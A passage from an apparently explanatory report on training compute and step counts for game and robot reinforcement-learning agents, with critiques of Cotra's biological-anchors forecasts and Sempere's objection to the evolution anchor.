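| OpenAI Five | Dota 2 | December 2019 | 6.7 × 10^22 |
| GOAT | many small games in a 3D world | July 2021 | 2.4 × 10^22 |
| Student of Games | board games and poker | December 2021 | 3.7 × 10^22 |
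| DreamerV3 | many tasks, including Minecraft | January 2023 | 2.2 × 10^20 |

The robot model OpenVLA (2024) matches AlphaStar's training compute of 1.1 × 10^23 FLOPs, but it started from a pretrained model and learned from recorded demonstrations.

The table gives no compute for many systems, including Agent57, DeepNash (which plays the board game Stratego) and several robots that learned to play football, jump over obstacles or play table tennis. One of these could have used more than AlphaStar. According to Epoch AI's *AI Models*, even the estimates in its most certain group may be off by a factor of three, which is about the size of AlphaStar's lead over Student of Games.

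The compute estimate for AlphaGo Zero has changed by much more. Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) listed AlphaGo Zero and a related program, AlphaGo Master, as the first models above 10^23 FLOPs. The newer table puts both below 10^21. For AlphaGo Zero, that is a drop of more than 150-fold, which is larger than Epoch AI's widest error range, a factor of 30.

The newer estimate may cover only the learning updates. AlphaGo Zero learned from about 6 billion positions, and one update on one position takes its largest network around 10^11 FLOPs. The product is about 6 × 10^20 FLOPs, close to the newer estimate. During self-play, the program also ran its network about 1,600 times to choose each move, which probably took far more compute than learning. OpenAI Five's total likewise leaves out the GPUs that chose its actions. If this explanation is right, the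 table understates the training compute of agents that search or play heavily during training.

The compute used by game agents peaked between 2017 and 2019 on either figure. Later agents could use less partly because methods improved. *AI and efficiency*, from OpenAI, estimates that a year after AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero needed one-eighth of the compute to reach the same level. Simulators that need little compute also made small networks practical, as in Gigaflow. The largest developers, meanwhile, turned to language models. Grok 4 used an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOPs, about 4,500 times AlphaStar's total.

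The number of steps in the largest well-documented runs has not grown since 2019 either. Gigaflow and Kinetix reached a trillion steps, compared with more than 10 trillion for OpenAI Five and about 5 trillion for OpenAI's Rubik's cube policy. The main change is that a trillion steps no longer requires tens of thousands of CPUs.

### Forecasts from brains and horizons

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors forecasts when AI could transform the economy. It estimates how many FLOPs it would take to train such a system, then when a developer could afford them. Several of its estimates use the human brain to set a rough size for the network, then a scaling law to estimate how much training a network of that size needs.

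Small errors in the scaling law's exponent can greatly change the forecast because the extrapolation is long. If the brain-sized network is 1,000 times larger than any in the experiments, and the best network size grows as compute to the power 0.5, training it takes a million times more compute. With an exponent of 0.76, the value that Hilton and colleagues found for Dota 2, it takes about 9,000 times more. With 0.4, at the low end of their results for simple video games, it takes about 30 million times more.

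Hilton and colleagues conclude that scaling exponents for reinforcement learning are in a similar range to those for models that generate text and images, but that nobody has measured them precisely enough for forecasting. The amount of training needed at a given network size also varies widely, for example between MNIST and Dota 2.

Cotra's estimates also include an "effective horizon length", which covers how long an agent waits for useful feedback and how rare and noisy that feedback is. The amount of training data is proportional to this length, so training would need 3,600 times as much data if feedback came after an hour instead of a second.

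The toy experiments by Hilton and colleagues support a weaker version of this rule, in which the number of steps needed is a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the horizon. If the fixed part were 1,000 units and each second of horizon added one more, lengthening the horizon from a second to an hour would multiply the total by only 4.6. For long enough horizons, the two rules give nearly the same answer. Hilton and colleagues do not know whether any realistic task has a horizon that long.

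Hilton and colleagues crudely estimate that an infinitely large network would need 100 to 1,000 times as much practice as a human to reach the same level in one-against-one Dota 2. People bring a lifetime of experience to the game, so a pretrained network might narrow the gap, but Hilton and colleagues don't estimate by how much.

### The cost of simulating evolution

Cotra's most demanding estimate, the evolution anchor, assumes that training a transformative model takes as much computation as all animal brains have performed since the first neurons. Sempere (2022) reproduces the calculation in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*. With about 10^21 animals alive at any time, each with a nematode-like brain performing about 10^4 FLOPs per second, the total over 10^16 seconds is about 10^41 FLOPs.

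Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of only 10% in the final forecast, but some readers treat it as an upper limit on the compute needed. They argue that if evolution produced intelligence with 10^41 FLOPs, an equally large computer search should be able to do the same.

Sempere objects that the calculation includes only the brains. Neurons respond to what an animal senses, so a rerun of evolution would also have to simulate the world around each animal. Similarly, a Go program has to track the board as well as run its network. Sempere does not know how detailed the simulated world would need to be. Minecraft runs on a computer capable of about 5 × 10^11 FLOPs per second, while simulating a planet with a realistic atmosphere might take more computing power than any existing supercomputer has.

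The size of the correction depends on what the simulation has to cover. Suppose a computer powerful enough to run Minecraft simulates each 10-by-10-metre square of the Earth's surface. There are about 5 × 10^12 squares, so simulating the world takes 2.5 × 10^24 FLOPs per second, a quarter of what the brains use. If every animal needs its own computer, the simulation takes 5 × 10^32 FLOPs per second, about 50 million times as much as the brains, and the anchor rises to nearly 10^49 FLOPs.

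According to Misha Yagudin, whom Sempere consulted, such a correction would be within the precision of the estimate if it added 10%, concerning if the environment took as much compute as the brains, and disastrous for the estimate if it were a factor of 10^10.

Cotra anticipated this objection in the report. For models that work with text, images or video, the environment takes almost no compute. For agents in richer worlds, Cotra thought that running the agent took roughly as much compute as running the game, and that larger networks could still do better on the same games. The costs of some systems support this. OpenAI spent about twice as much on running and training the Dota 2 network as on the game, and containers for language-model agents cost a fraction of what the model does. But for small policies in complex physics, such as the surgical robot's soft-object task, simulation takes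 nearly all of the time.

Another reply follows from Hilton and colleagues' rule about networks that need much less compute than their environment. A worm's brain would need about 50 million times less compute than a simulated world of its own, so under the rule a developer with that budget would do better to simulate fewer animals with larger brains. This is only suggestive, because the rule describes neural networks trained with PPO and evolution works differently.

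Cotra also notes that evolution was probably wasteful, since natural populations were larger than a search for intelligence would need and survival is a noisy signal of ability. These points lower the estimate, while including the missing environment would raise it. The net effect on Cotra's forecast is probably small because the anchor has little weight. Sempere suggests that readers change their forecasts by between 0.1% and 10%, depending on how much they relied on the anchor, and calls for research on the simplest world that could produce intelligent life.

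### Which trends can be extended

The longest usable series is FLOPs per run for large language models. It has many data points and has grown steadily, so it can support forecasts a few years ahead if spending keeps rising. Game and robot agents have no comparable trend, because their series peaks in 2019 and many later entries are blank. Extrapolation works better within a single game. Zheng and colleagues predicted agents' ratings fairly well at 100 times the compute in the data they had fitted, but their method cannot forecast results in a different game.

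Steps per run are easy to find in papers but hard to compare. Our World in Data's *Datapoints used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* counts game time steps, images and words as separate units and compares systems only within the same domain. Even within games, a step can cover one frame or several and can count one agent's move or a whole team's.

Only scattered figures exist for cost per step. Dorner cites a 2019 system that processed a billion frames of a 3D game for $25, or about $100 per billion steps if the agent acted on every fourth frame. Gigaflow's trillion steps cost about $8 per billion. The two systems used different tasks, networks and hardware, so comparing them does not give a rate of decline in cost.

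Measuring the trend properly would require training agents to the same score on the same task with each new generation of simulators, and recording dollars, steps and FLOPs separately. It would also require counting the experiments before the final run, which Dorner and OpenAI both left out. PufferAI's sweeps of 200 runs per game give an idea of how large that omission can be.
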